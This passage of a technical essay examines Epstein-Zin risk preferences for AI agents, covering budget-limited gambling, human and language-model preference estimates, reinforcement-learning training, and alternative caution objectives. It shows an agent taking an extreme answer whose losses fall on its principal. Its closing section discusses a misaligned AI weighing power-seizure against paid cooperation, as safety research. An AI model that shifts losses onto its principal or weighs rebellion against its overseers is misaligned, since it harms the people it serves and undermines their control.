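| Extreme answer | 10, or −100 with a 5% chance | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent and the principal start from the same payoffs. With one round left and a budget of 10, the agent chooses the extreme answer because it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. The principal bears the whole loss and would prefer the moderate answer.

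Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour depends on its budget and on the time left. With a large enough budget, it picks the action with the best true average, and the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. With a small budget and many rounds left, it can favour survival even when this considerably lowers its average payoff. With a small budget near the end, it can choose the action with the best upside, however large the possible loss. Exact calculations for the assistant, a coin game and a randomly generated problem with ten actions agreed with these results.

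A larger penalty for the bad outcome has no effect once the loss exceeds the budget. The principal can instead reward outcomes that the dangerous action never produces. In the example, asking for more detail is the only action that produces a neutral reaction from the user, so a bonus of more than 8 for that reaction would change the agent's choice. If every action shares some outcomes with the dangerous one, such a bonus may not work.

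A mismatch in planning horizons causes a similar problem. A principal may care about many more rounds than the agent plans for, and an agent with a short horizon has less reason to protect its budget. Lengthening the agent's horizon can correct this, but the horizon has to be extended further when the safer action improves the chance of survival only slightly.

Risk aversion does not solve the problem if the designer applies it after limiting the losses. With a budget of 10, both the moderate and the extreme answer leave the agent with either 20 units or none. The extreme answer leaves it with none less often, so the agent prefers that answer at any γ that lets the formula rank them. A high γ might make the agent ask for more detail, but only if it has that option. The designer has to include the full loss before applying risk aversion. If the principal has 1,000 units and γ applies to that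 total, then at γ = 2 the moderate answer is worth 1,006.9 units and the extreme answer 1,003.9.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried the coin game on five language models. A player starts with $1 and in each round takes either a certain $1 or an even chance of winning or losing $10. The game stops if the money runs out. With three rounds and losses limited to the player's balance, starting with the gamble gives an average final balance of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the certain dollar. With ten rounds, starting with the certain dollar is better.

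All five models chose the certain dollar in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the gamble when allowed to think as long as they needed, and the certain dollar when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, chose the certain dollar.

The researchers present these as illustrations, not as statistical evidence. The prompt told the models to maximise expected returns, and the published answers suggest that they made the same choice for different reasons. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly treated a loss as leaving them with nothing, while Claude wrote that a loss would leave it at −$9 and gambled anyway. Still, someone who tested an agent's risk aversion with a small budget close to a deadline could mistake the effect of limited losses for a preference for risk.

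## Where would the agent's parameters come from?

After deciding what counts as resource use and how long a period lasts, a designer still has to choose values for γ, ψ and β. These could be based on studies of people, on the principal's preferences, on a language model's existing dispositions, or on how far the agent should trust its own forecasts.

### Estimates from people

Economists' estimates of ψ fall on both sides of 1, and whether ψ is above or below 1 determines whether a more risk-averse agent keeps a larger or smaller reserve against uncertain returns. Fitting Bansal and Yaron's long-run-risk model to US consumption and share prices from 1930 to 2015 gives a γ of 9.67 and a ψ of 2.18, with a standard error of 0.21 on ψ. If the model is right, a ψ below 1 is therefore very unlikely.

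*The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Calvet, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) estimated γ and ψ from the wealth and risky investments of a large panel of Swedish households. The median γ was 7.50 and the median ψ was 0.70. Households differed modestly in γ, with a standard deviation of 0.97, but widely in ψ, with a standard deviation of 3.17, and the two were almost unrelated. Under time-additive utility, a household with a γ of 7.50 would have a ψ of 0.13, and ψ would always fall as γ rose. These results therefore favour separate parameters.

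Literature surveys give lower figures. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates of ψ from 169 studies and found that researchers too often discard negative and insignificant results, which raises the average by about 0.5. The corrected average for estimates from economy-wide data is zero. In an earlier working paper, Havranek (2013) put the corrected average for asset holders at 0.3 to 0.4 and concluded that values above 0.8 conflict with most of the evidence.

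Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, did the same for 1,021 estimates of γ from studies that separate it from ψ. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an average of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The values researchers use in their models are typically higher than the estimates.

The table applies three sets of values to the earlier reserve, which does 1.2 or 0.9 units of work per unit kept, with equal probability. The agent starts with 100 units, and β is 0.9 in every row. The last row combines the corrected average γ from economics with the middle of Havranek's range for asset holders.

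| Source of the values | γ | ψ | Share spent each period | Average reserve after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share prices | 9.67 | 2.18 | 23.7% | 11 |
| Swedish households | 7.50 | 0.70 | 6.5% | 83 |
| Corrected averages | 1 | 0.35 | 6.0% | 88 |

An agent with the share-price values runs its reserve down almost completely, although its γ is the highest of the three.

Values fitted to share prices have the strong advantage of coming from real decisions with a lot of money at stake. But they describe an imaginary household whose choices would produce the observed prices if the rest of the model were correct. The high ψ, for instance, comes partly from the low return on safe assets and partly from share prices tending to fall when consumption becomes more volatile. If prices fall at those times for a reason the model leaves out, the estimate of ψ will be wrong. The estimate of γ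 also depends on the model, and drops to 7.98 in a version that holds volatility constant.

People might also reject these values if they saw what the values imply, such as the 31% timing premium that Epstein and colleagues found implausible. Stanca finds that standard values also imply that people would sacrifice an unreasonably large fraction of their wealth to remove all persistence from consumption growth. Matching prices is a fair test of a theory of markets, but it doesn't show that anyone would endorse the preferences on reflection.

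Estimates of human impatience matter less for an agent, because its tasks are short. The median Swedish household discounts the future by about 4.08% a year, or 0.34% a month. At that rate the archive-searching program would weight the first and last nights of its month almost equally, and its deadline would affect its plan far more than β would.

### The principal's attitudes

The most relevant attitudes seem to be those of the people the agent works for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes two ways of using them. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits the attitude, and users pick from a menu, as savers do with pension funds. In one such menu, the aggressive portfolio returned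 10.0% a year with a worst loss of 44.4%, while the conservative one returned 8.1% with a worst loss of 14.0%. Savers can compare these figures without knowing about utility functions.

The choice between the two depends partly on why the user's attitude matters. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's pension and wins. The client has lost nothing if caution is only a means to having money, but the adviser has wronged them if they care about not being exposed to such risks. An assistant that writes emails in its user's name has a strong reason to copy the user's attitude, since other people will take its choices as the user's own. The archive-searching program has much less reason to, because its principal mainly wants the documents.

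A proxy agent also needs an accurate measure of its user's attitude to risk, which is hard to get. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people made ten choices between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. Over the ten choices, the chance of the higher prize in each lottery rose from 10% to 100%. Someone indifferent to risk would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch. Between 56% and 81% of subjects, depending on the condition, were risk-averse, with γ typically around 0.3 to 0.5.

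The laboratory estimate of 0.4 is far below the Swedish median of 7.50, partly because γ depends on the total to which it applies. That estimate comes from treating a few dollars as all the subject has, while Calvet and colleagues use a household's wealth. A designer who applied 0.4 to a principal's whole compute budget would get a much less cautious agent than a designer who started from the household data.

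Holt and Laury also found that people were more risk-averse with real money than their answers to hypothetical questions predicted, especially when the stakes were high. Different ways of asking even give different answers about which of two people is more risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore advise against fitting precise parameters to hypothetical lotteries.

Even a well-designed question may not separate the values of γ that matter. A survey in Germany asked people to imagine winning €100,000 and being offered an asset that would double or halve in value in two years, with equal chances. They could invest nothing or any multiple of €20,000. Investing €20,000 would leave them with €120,000 or €90,000. Someone with no other wealth should choose this if their γ is between about 1.6 and 4.9, and invest nothing if it is higher. People with a γ of 5 and people with a γ of 10 should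 therefore give the same answer.

Simply asking people how willing they are to take risks worked better. The same researchers surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that the answers were fairly reliable and predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs. Attitudes to risk in driving, health, money and other areas of life were correlated at around 0.5, and a single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using a 0-to-10 version of this question to sort users into five broad classes, then adjusting the agent within one area as it observes the user's choices there. This could give a designer a rough range for γ, but it is too coarse to choose between 7 and 8.

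People's willingness to take a risk also depends on how many times they will face it. Many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but accept a hundred of them. The hundred tosses gain $12,500 on average and lose money only about 7% of the time. If an agent will make hundreds of small choices, the designer should ask the principal about the total result, because an answer about a single choice would make the agent too cautious.

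These methods measure attitudes to risk, not ψ. For an agent, ψ may depend more on the task than on the principal's temperament. A principal can more easily say how bad an hour without network monitoring would be than how they feel about substitution over time.

Some users will want an agent to take risks that fall on other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that copies a passenger who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the limit. Their options range from copying the user's attitude to risk completely, through copying it within limits, to using a single attitude fixed by the developer. They favour the off-the-shelf approach because developers share responsibility for an agent's actions and because the data needed to copy a user closely are poor.

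Limits on γ alone would be an unreliable safeguard for an Epstein-Zin agent, since a higher γ can make it skip a check. Harm to other people belongs in the value the designer assigns to each outcome, because an agent whose objective omits that harm will ignore it at any γ. A direct prohibition is safer still for conduct that nobody is allowed to choose, such as dangerous driving.

When the developer doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends adopting the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that this rule treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than denying them a chance of gain, which is already a risk-averse judgment. A developer who follows the rule should therefore defend that judgment and not present the setting as neutral.

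### What language models already prefer

An agent built on a language model will trade risk against return even if nobody sets its parameters. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured these defaults in twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several with public weights. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers read the strength of each preference from the model's internal scores for the two letters if its weights were public, and estimated it from repeated answers otherwise.

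They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

expected return − b × (variance + squared expected return),

with returns in percent. Every model was risk-averse. The penalty b ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For small risks, b is roughly γ/200, so these figures correspond to a γ of about 0.6 to 2.3, well below the Swedish households.

The difference between models is large enough to change decisions. By these estimates, Qwen3-8B would prefer a portfolio that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 40% to one that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, while Ministral would prefer the reverse. A principal who switched models could change the agent's attitude to risk without noticing.

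The models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were rarely circular. But when the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster note that this instability affects choices mainly when the options are close in value. Those choices are also the ones needed to estimate γ precisely, so an estimate from only a few questions could be badly wrong.

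Measurements of time preference are less stable. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire with choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of human subjects. Under the questionnaire's usual formula, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today at the human rate and at least $87 at the models' rates. Asking the models to reason step by step made the 4-billion-parameter version more impatient and the 8-billion-parameter version more patient.

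The same researchers tested whether models take account of a deadline. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when the money was needed within one to five years. Only the smaller sum would arrive by the deadline, but Qwen3-4B chose the larger one about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the thirty models tested, only leading commercial models, including o3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some smaller Claude models chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. If a model chooses a reward that arrives too late to count, its choice provides little evidence about its β.

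Prompt wording also affects a model's time preferences. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. They only partly adjusted their choices to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for, which is a weakness in an agent meant to act as a proxy.

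Using these defaults requires no extra design work, but nobody chose them for the task, and they vary with the model and the prompt. A designer should still measure them, because they may influence what the model does wherever the stated objective leaves a choice open. Developers can also change them through training.

### What a test for ψ would need

None of these three experiments identifies ψ. The portfolio choices involve no sequence of periods. The choices between dated rewards do involve time, but they mix ψ with β. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 100 units now and 105 next period, with nothing at any other date. For ψ above 1, the Epstein-Zin formula then requires

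β × 1.05^(1−1/ψ) = 1.

A β of 0.976 with a ψ of 2 satisfies this, and so does a β of 0.952 with a ψ so high that the agent cares only about the discounted total. More questions of the same kind would not help, because every pair that fits one answer fits all the others.

To separate the two, a tester can let the agent divide a budget between periods at two different known returns. Suppose it has 100 units and two periods. When kept units hold their value, it uses 52.6 now and 47.4 later, a ratio of 0.90. When each kept unit does the work of 1.5, it uses 42.5 now and gets 86.3 units of work later, a ratio of 2.03. By the earlier rule for riskless plans, the ratio is (βR)^ψ, so

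ψ = log(2.03/0.90)/log(1.5) = 2.

The first ratio then gives a β of 0.95. Because nothing is uncertain, γ cannot affect either answer.

To measure γ, the tester needs gambles that change the agent's use by the same proportion in every period, with the result known before any use begins. A gamble confined to one period would measure a mixture of γ and ψ. For example, the tester could offer the agent a choice between a guaranteed amount in every period and a single coin toss that gives it either 120 units in every period or 90 units in every period, then vary the guaranteed amount until the agent switches.

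The earlier test, which offers early news the agent cannot use, would then check the formula itself. If an agent with γ = 10 and ψ = 2 gives up nothing for the news, Epstein-Zin preferences describe its behaviour badly, even if they fit its other answers well.

The tester should repeat each question with different wording, option order and budget sizes. Observing the agent as it spends a real budget on a real task would be better still. People misjudge how they would act when the stakes are real, and a language model's answers about an imaginary budget may be no better a guide to what it does as an agent.

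### Distrust of the agent's own model

A designer can also treat risk aversion as distrust of the agent's forecasts. This interpretation comes from Hansen and Sargent's risk-sensitive preferences, where k sets risk aversion.

Let p be the probabilities in the agent's model and q some other set of probabilities for the same outcomes. Relative entropy measures how far q is from p:

D(q, p) = Σ q log(q/p).

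It is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. The risk-sensitive value of an uncertain future V is equal to a worst case:

−(1/k) log E[exp(−kV)] = min over q of { E_q[V] + (1/k) D(q, p) },

where E_q is the average under q. It is as if an opponent chose the probabilities to make the plan look as bad as possible, but had to pay a penalty for departing from the agent's model. A higher k makes departures cheaper.

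To see why the two sides are equal, let q* be the probabilities proportional to p × exp(−kV), which shift weight towards bad outcomes. Taking logarithms and substituting shows that, for any q, the expression in braces equals the left side plus (1/k) D(q, q*). That term is never negative and is zero when q = q*, so q* is the worst case.

In the earlier example of permanent failure, with k at 5, success worth 1 and failure worth 0, the worst case raises the chance of failure from 1% to 60%. The average value under those odds is 0.40, and adding the penalty of 0.42 gives the 0.82 found before.

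Stanca shows that a similar interpretation applies to a broad class of recursive preferences that includes Epstein-Zin preferences. When γ is above 1, the same algebra works with the logarithm of V, and the certainty equivalent satisfies

log CE = min over q of { E_q[log V] + D(q, p)/(γ−1) }.

For the reserve that is equally likely to do 120 or 90 units of work, the worst-case chance of the low result is 57% when γ is 2 and 93% when γ is 10.

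Hansen and Sargent decide how much distrust is reasonable by asking how often a statistician would confuse the agent's model with the worst-case model. Given a record of past results, the statistician picks the model that makes the record more likely. With no data, this choice is wrong half the time, and the error rate falls as the record gets longer. If the error rate is close to zero, the agent is guarding against a model that the evidence has already ruled out. Hansen and Sargent therefore choose k so that the two models remain hard to tell apart.

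By that standard, a k of 5 was excessive in the failure example. Only ten runs would be enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 60% one with an error rate of about 0.3%. With 100 runs and an error rate of 10%, the worst case would be a failure rate of about 5%, which corresponds to a k of about 1.65.

The table does the same for the reserve, again with an error rate of 10%.

| Past periods on record | Worst-case chance of the low result | γ |
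|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93% | about 10 |
| 20 | 76% | about 5 |
| 100 | 63% | about 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 54% | about 1.6 |

A γ of 10 is therefore a reasonable response to a price history of six periods, but it is hard to justify as distrust after a hundred periods. This method has a clear advantage over the others because the designer can explain the number by pointing to the agent's evidence. But the error rate is still a matter of judgment, and a principal may still dislike large losses long after the agent's forecasts have become reliable.

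The method also gives the least guidance about rare, irreversible failures, because the agent may have no record of similar cases. With no record, the error rate is 50% whatever k is, so the rule sets no upper limit on caution. The worst case can also only reweight outcomes that already have some probability in the agent's model. If the agent is certain that its budget is sufficient, D is infinite for any q that gives a shortfall positive probability, so no amount of distrust will make the agent keep more in reserve.

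This calculation doesn't give a value for ψ, because it compares only probabilities. Suppose two agents share the record of 100 periods, so both have γ = 2.8, and both have β = 0.9. The one with ψ = 0.5 spends 6.1% of its budget each period, and the one with ψ = 2 spends 17.4%. To choose between them, the designer has to know how much the principal loses when work arrives unevenly.

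## Can an agent be trained on this objective?

Researchers have trained programs on the Epstein-Zin formula for problems in finance and economics, but apparently nobody has trained a language-model agent on it. The standard training methods need changes first.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected discounted sum of rewards. Many methods also learn a value function, V, which estimates the sum still to come from each state. After each step, the program calculates a target, r + βV(s′), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state, and moves its estimate for the previous state slightly towards that target. One observed step is enough because the target is right on average for the current value function, so errors from lucky and unlucky steps cancel over many updates.

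That cancellation depends on the expectation entering the formula linearly. The Epstein-Zin formula averages V^(1−γ) over the possible next states, then raises the average to a power, so a target from one observed step is no longer right on average. The value of a plan is also generally not a discounted sum of rewards.

### What a reward can express

A designer might look for a reward whose discounted sum ranks plans in the same order as the Epstein-Zin formula. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be treated as maximising an expected sum of rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal.

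Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions. They start from a ranking of probability distributions over histories, which are records of what an agent observed and did. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the ranking if and only if it satisfies the four expected-utility axioms and one more. The extra axiom requires that

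u(step, then history) = r(step) + g(step) × u(history),

where u is utility and g is a discount between 0 and 1. Adding a step to the front of two histories must therefore multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

Epstein-Zin preferences violate this axiom unless γ = 1/ψ, even if the agent learns everything before the first period. With the settings of the three-date example (ψ = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 2), the utility of a history worth V is −1/V, and adding a period with one unit of use changes V to √V. For histories worth 1 and 4, the difference in utility then falls from 0.75 to 0.5, a factor of 0.67. For histories worth 4 and 16, it rises from 0.19 to 0.25, a factor of 1.33. If γ is 1 instead, the agent is time-additive and the factor is 0.5 in both cases.

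When news arrives during the plan, the independence axiom fails too, as explained earlier. If histories don't record the news, an Epstein-Zin agent doesn't even have a single ranking of distributions over them.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) considers adding a second signal that multiplies later rewards. This doesn't help here, because the multiplier depends on the step just taken, while the factor in the example depends on what comes after it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards also rule out goals with incomparable or incommensurable outcomes. Epstein-Zin preferences satisfy that restriction as long as failure has a positive value.

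Ordinary rewards are sufficient in the two cases where the formula reduces to expected utility. The first is when γ = 1/ψ, and the reward is the power utility of each period's use. The second is when everything of value arrives at the end of a task of fixed length, and the reward is the power utility of the final result.

A reward can also reproduce Epstein-Zin behaviour, but the designer must first solve the original problem to find the best policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* then assigns +1 to the action that policy would take and −1 to any other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward, and gives efficient algorithms that find one when it exists. These algorithms assume a finite environment that the designer fully knows.

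*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) separates attitudes to time and risk differently, by combining risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with general forms of discounting. It notes that researchers usually treat the discount factor as a fixed setting and pay little attention to how it changes the learned policy. Discounting determines how much later periods count, but it doesn't set ψ.

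### Training with a different target

A designer can instead keep the learning process and replace the target. Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, does this in five steps:

1. A neural network called the critic estimates V for the current state.
2. The program draws K possible next states that could follow its chosen action, using past data or a model.
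3. It applies the critic to each of them and forms the power mean, ((1/K) × Σ V(s′)^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)), as an estimate of the certainty equivalent.
4. It combines this estimate with present use in the Epstein-Zin aggregator. The result is the target.
5. It moves the critic's estimate towards the target. It also makes the action more likely if the target was above the old estimate, and less likely if it was below.

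The earlier two-period plan uses 60 units now and then 120 or 90, with γ at 10, ψ at 2 and no discounting. The certainty equivalent of the second period is 96.4, and the critic's correct target is 77.1. If the critic had estimated 75, training would raise the estimate and make the action more likely.

With only one sampled next state, γ has no effect on the target, because the power mean of a single number is that number. The target in this example would be 87.4 or 74.2, with an average of 80.8. That is almost the value of a plan certain to yield 105 units next period, so the program would learn to ignore the risk.

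### When the samples miss the failure

A rare failure requires many more samples. In the earlier example, the plan has a 1% chance of failure, with success worth 100 and failure worth 10. Ten independent samples contain no failure about 90% of the time (0.99^10 = 0.904), and the program then values the plan at 100, as if it were safe. The table shows the average estimate for different numbers of samples.

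| Samples | Chance that none is a failure | Average estimate, γ = 2 | Average estimate, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95.4 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 37% | 92.3 | 46.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91.8 | 16.8 |
| Exact value | | 91.7 | 16.7 |

With ten samples, the average estimate is 4% too high when γ is 2 and more than five times too high when γ is 10. Individual estimates also vary widely. At γ = 10, one failure among the ten samples lowers the estimate from 100 to 12.9.

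*Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (Peng and Guo, 2026) shows that the bias is approximately half the variance of the sampled average times the curvature of the function applied to it. For the power mean, that function curves upwards at any positive γ, so the estimate is too high on average whenever there is risk. An agent trained with few samples will therefore tend to be less cautious than its γ implies.

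If the designer knows which failure matters, the program can sample it deliberately and weight it by its true probability. In this example, one success with a weight of 0.99 and one failure with a weight of 0.01 give the exact answer. The method requires a good estimate of the 1% failure probability, and it doesn't account for failures that nobody has thought of.

### The test on Korean funds

Chang trained agents to divide money among 110 exchange-traded funds listed in South Korea. Chang split the price history at ten points, each time training on the earlier part and testing on later data. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, scaled to a year. The table gives averages over the ten splits for PPO, a common training algorithm.

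| Objective | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of returns | 1.22 | 12.3% | −6.5% |
| Return minus a penalty for variance | 1.43 | 13.7% | −3.7% |
| Epstein-Zin formula | 2.07 | 10.4% | 8.2% |

These results favour the Epstein-Zin formula, but the evidence is weak. Chang ran each objective once per split, and the Sharpe ratios for both the formula and the discounted baseline had a standard deviation of about 1 across splits. The test periods probably overlap, because the splits cut the same history at different points. With another algorithm, A2C, the variance penalty did slightly better than the formula (2.61 against 2.48).

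Equal weighting, which requires no training, did better than any of the PPO agents. Chang reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.3 to 2.7 for it, but the only matching figures in the detailed results are for agents labelled "Random". The largest fall for those agents was also much smaller, at about 6.7%.

There is little sign that risk aversion caused the improvement. The main experiment used γ = 5 and ten samples. Chang also varied the number of samples for each of four training window lengths. The Sharpe ratio, averaged over the four lengths, was 2.43 with one sample, 0.46 with ten and 1.42 with twenty. The best result therefore came with one sample, when γ has no effect on the target.

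γ does enter the method elsewhere, but in a way that looks wrong. To judge an action, the program also counts results from later steps, with weights that should correct for the curved formula. As published, these weights contain the factor 1−γ, which is −4 here. If the program follows the published formula, a better-than-expected result at the next step counts against the action that led to it.

The test provides almost no evidence about ψ. Chang sets consumption to a fraction of wealth but never subtracts it from wealth, so wealth grows at the same rate whatever the fraction. The experiment therefore lacks the trade-off between consuming and preserving wealth that Chang interprets as a kind of survival instinct that makes the agent more careful. An agent free to choose the fraction would do best to make it as large as possible.

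The experiment also kept ψ at 1. At that value, the fraction multiplies every portfolio's value by the same factor, so it cannot change which portfolio is best. Even at another ψ, the best portfolio would depend on γ alone if returns were independent from one period to the next. A test of the separation would need to subtract spending from the budget and vary ψ while holding γ fixed. It should also include a time-additive version of the same algorithm, so that only the preferences differ.

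### Methods that let the agent spend

Matthew Dixon, Igor Gvozdanovic and Dominic O'Kane studied the choice between spending and saving in a 2025 paper in the *SIAM Journal on Financial Mathematics*. According to Finadium's summary, *Time consistent reinforcement learning for optimal consumption applied to SPY*, they used a form of Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state. They compared its policies with those from two established numerical methods on a problem of consuming from wealth, then applied the method to a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The summary gives no error figures.

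In July 2026, Peng and Guo published a method that deals with the sampling bias more directly. They train a separate network to predict the certainty equivalent for each state and action, comparing its predictions with the samples after raising both to the power 1−γ. The sampled average is unbiased on that scale, so errors can cancel over many updates, and the program never has to convert the average of a small sample back into a certainty equivalent.

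Their program then adjusts the policy to maximise the aggregator directly. It needs only a simulator of what follows each action, not equations for the best choice. For stability, it updates the policy less often than the other networks and calculates training targets with a slowly changing copy of the certainty-equivalent network.

The power scale is still awkward to train on when failures are rare. At γ = 10, V^(1−γ) is a billion times larger for a failure worth 10 than for a success worth 100, so a few samples can dominate training. Peng and Guo split the certainty equivalent in their Epstein-Zin problems into an ordinary average and a correction for risk, and use a separate network for each.

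Their largest test had 100 state variables and 50 controls, and the error in the value function was below 0.01% of the exact solution. That problem used the exponential certainty equivalent of risk-sensitive preferences. Their two Epstein-Zin tests were much smaller:

| Problem | State variables | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| An economy with changing volatility | 3 | Below 0.0001 for the value equation and below 0.001 for the conditions for the best choices |
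| Investment with predictable returns, γ = 20 | 6 | Mostly below 0.0001 |

The errors in the table measure how closely the equations balance, not the distance from a known answer. Peng and Guo calculated them by varying one state variable at a time and holding the others at typical values, which leaves unusual combinations unchecked. The random shocks in all four applications follow bell curves. None of the applications includes a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, so the results don't show that the method would learn to avoid one.

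As Peng and Guo note, in 2023 Friedl and colleagues had already applied neural networks to a larger Epstein-Zin problem, a climate model with 12 state variables, but did not report comparable errors. They calculated the certainty equivalent by numerical integration over three random shocks, which becomes impractical with more shocks.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions*, keep the certainty-equivalent network but train the policy to minimise violations of the conditions for an optimal choice, such as the condition that moving a little use between periods gains nothing. This lets them impose explicit limits on the agent's choices. Errors were generally between 0.0001 and 0.001, with larger ones mainly near binding limits. For an agent with a compute budget, limits are likely to bind when the reserve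 is nearly empty and a mistake matters most. The designer must also write down the conditions, which is difficult for an agent that edits files or browses the web.

### What language-model agents would add

The state of a language-model agent includes a long text and the condition of every file and service it can change. Nobody has shown that a critic can estimate Epstein-Zin values accurately in such states. Chang notes that the Epstein-Zin target requires a learned value function, but some popular training methods, such as group relative policy optimisation, don't use one. They score whole runs against one another instead.

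Sampling is another obstacle because a language-model agent would have to return to the same state and repeat its action, while a fund manager's program can draw possible returns from a table. Yan and colleagues restarted tasks from a saved state to compare short and long reasoning, so this is possible in a test environment. For a run of 50 steps, ten samples per step would mean 500 extra actions. Reliably estimating a 1% chance of failure would take a thousand samples per step, or 50,000 extra actions. Outside a test environment, the agent could not repeat an irreversible action.

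The budget problem behind the earlier spending rule would make an easy first experiment, because its exact answers are known. The designer would train models on that problem and compare their spending with the earlier table. With ψ at 2, for instance, a model trained with γ at 10 should spend a larger share of its budget than one trained with γ at 2. The designer could then give the same models a coding task with a limited number of tokens, to see whether the trained attitudes carry over or the models return to their defaults.

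## How does it compare with other ways to make an agent cautious?

The main alternatives to Epstein-Zin preferences for making an agent cautious are a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, an objective that depends only on the worst outcomes, and a hard limit on what the agent may do. None of them has a parameter like ψ, and they respond to risk differently.

### One reserve, several kinds of caution

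Suppose an agent has 100 units to hold for the next period, when it may need 20 units for a repair. It can hold them in three ways:

- Prepaid credits will do exactly 100 units of work.
- Reserved capacity will do 120 units, or 60 with a 5% chance.
- The spot market will provide 150 units, or only 5 with a 3% chance.

Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the certainty equivalent of an uncertain amount X is −(1/α) log E[e^(−αX)], where α sets the degree of caution. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes up to a chosen share, such as the worst 5%. The methods in the last two rows of the table maximise the average but exclude any option that is too likely to leave fewer than 20 units.

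| Objective | Credits | Reserved capacity | Spot market | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 117 | 145.7 | Spot market |
| Epstein-Zin, γ = 2 | 100 | 114.3 | 80.2 | Reserved capacity |
| Epstein-Zin, γ = 10 | 100 | 83.4 | 7.4 | Credits |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 100 | 116.0 | 140.7 | Spot market |
| CARA, α = 0.05 | 100 | 106.6 | 74.7 | Reserved capacity |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 100 | 105 | 128.3 | Spot market |
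| CVaR, worst 5% | 100 | 60 | 63 | Credits |
| Average, with at most a 5% chance of a shortfall | 100 | 117 | 145.7 | Spot market |
| Average, with at most a 1% chance of a shortfall | 100 | 117 | Excluded | Reserved capacity |

All the methods can be adjusted to make an agent bolder or more careful, so a single choice is little help in telling them apart. Their differences are clearer when the budget changes. Suppose every amount except the 20 units needed for the repair is ten times larger. The Epstein-Zin agent with γ = 2 still reserves capacity, because the proportions are the same. The CARA agent with α = 0.05 switches to credits, because it could now fall 600 units short of the good result instead of 60. The agent with the 1% limit switches to the spot market, where even the bad outcome now leaves 50 units, enough for the repair.

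### Constant absolute risk aversion

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make the most detailed case for CARA in AI systems in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They are concerned with misaligned AIs, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to seize power because it has little to lose. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs for their work and training them to value resources according to

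u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's net worth plus the discounted value of its future payments.

Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar. A rebellion has a 50% chance of gaining a vast fortune and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. If the AI cooperates, it believes there is a 51% chance that it will receive a promised payment x. Utility can never exceed 1, so the AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

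which requires about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI indifferent to risk would want about 98% of what a successful rebellion would bring.

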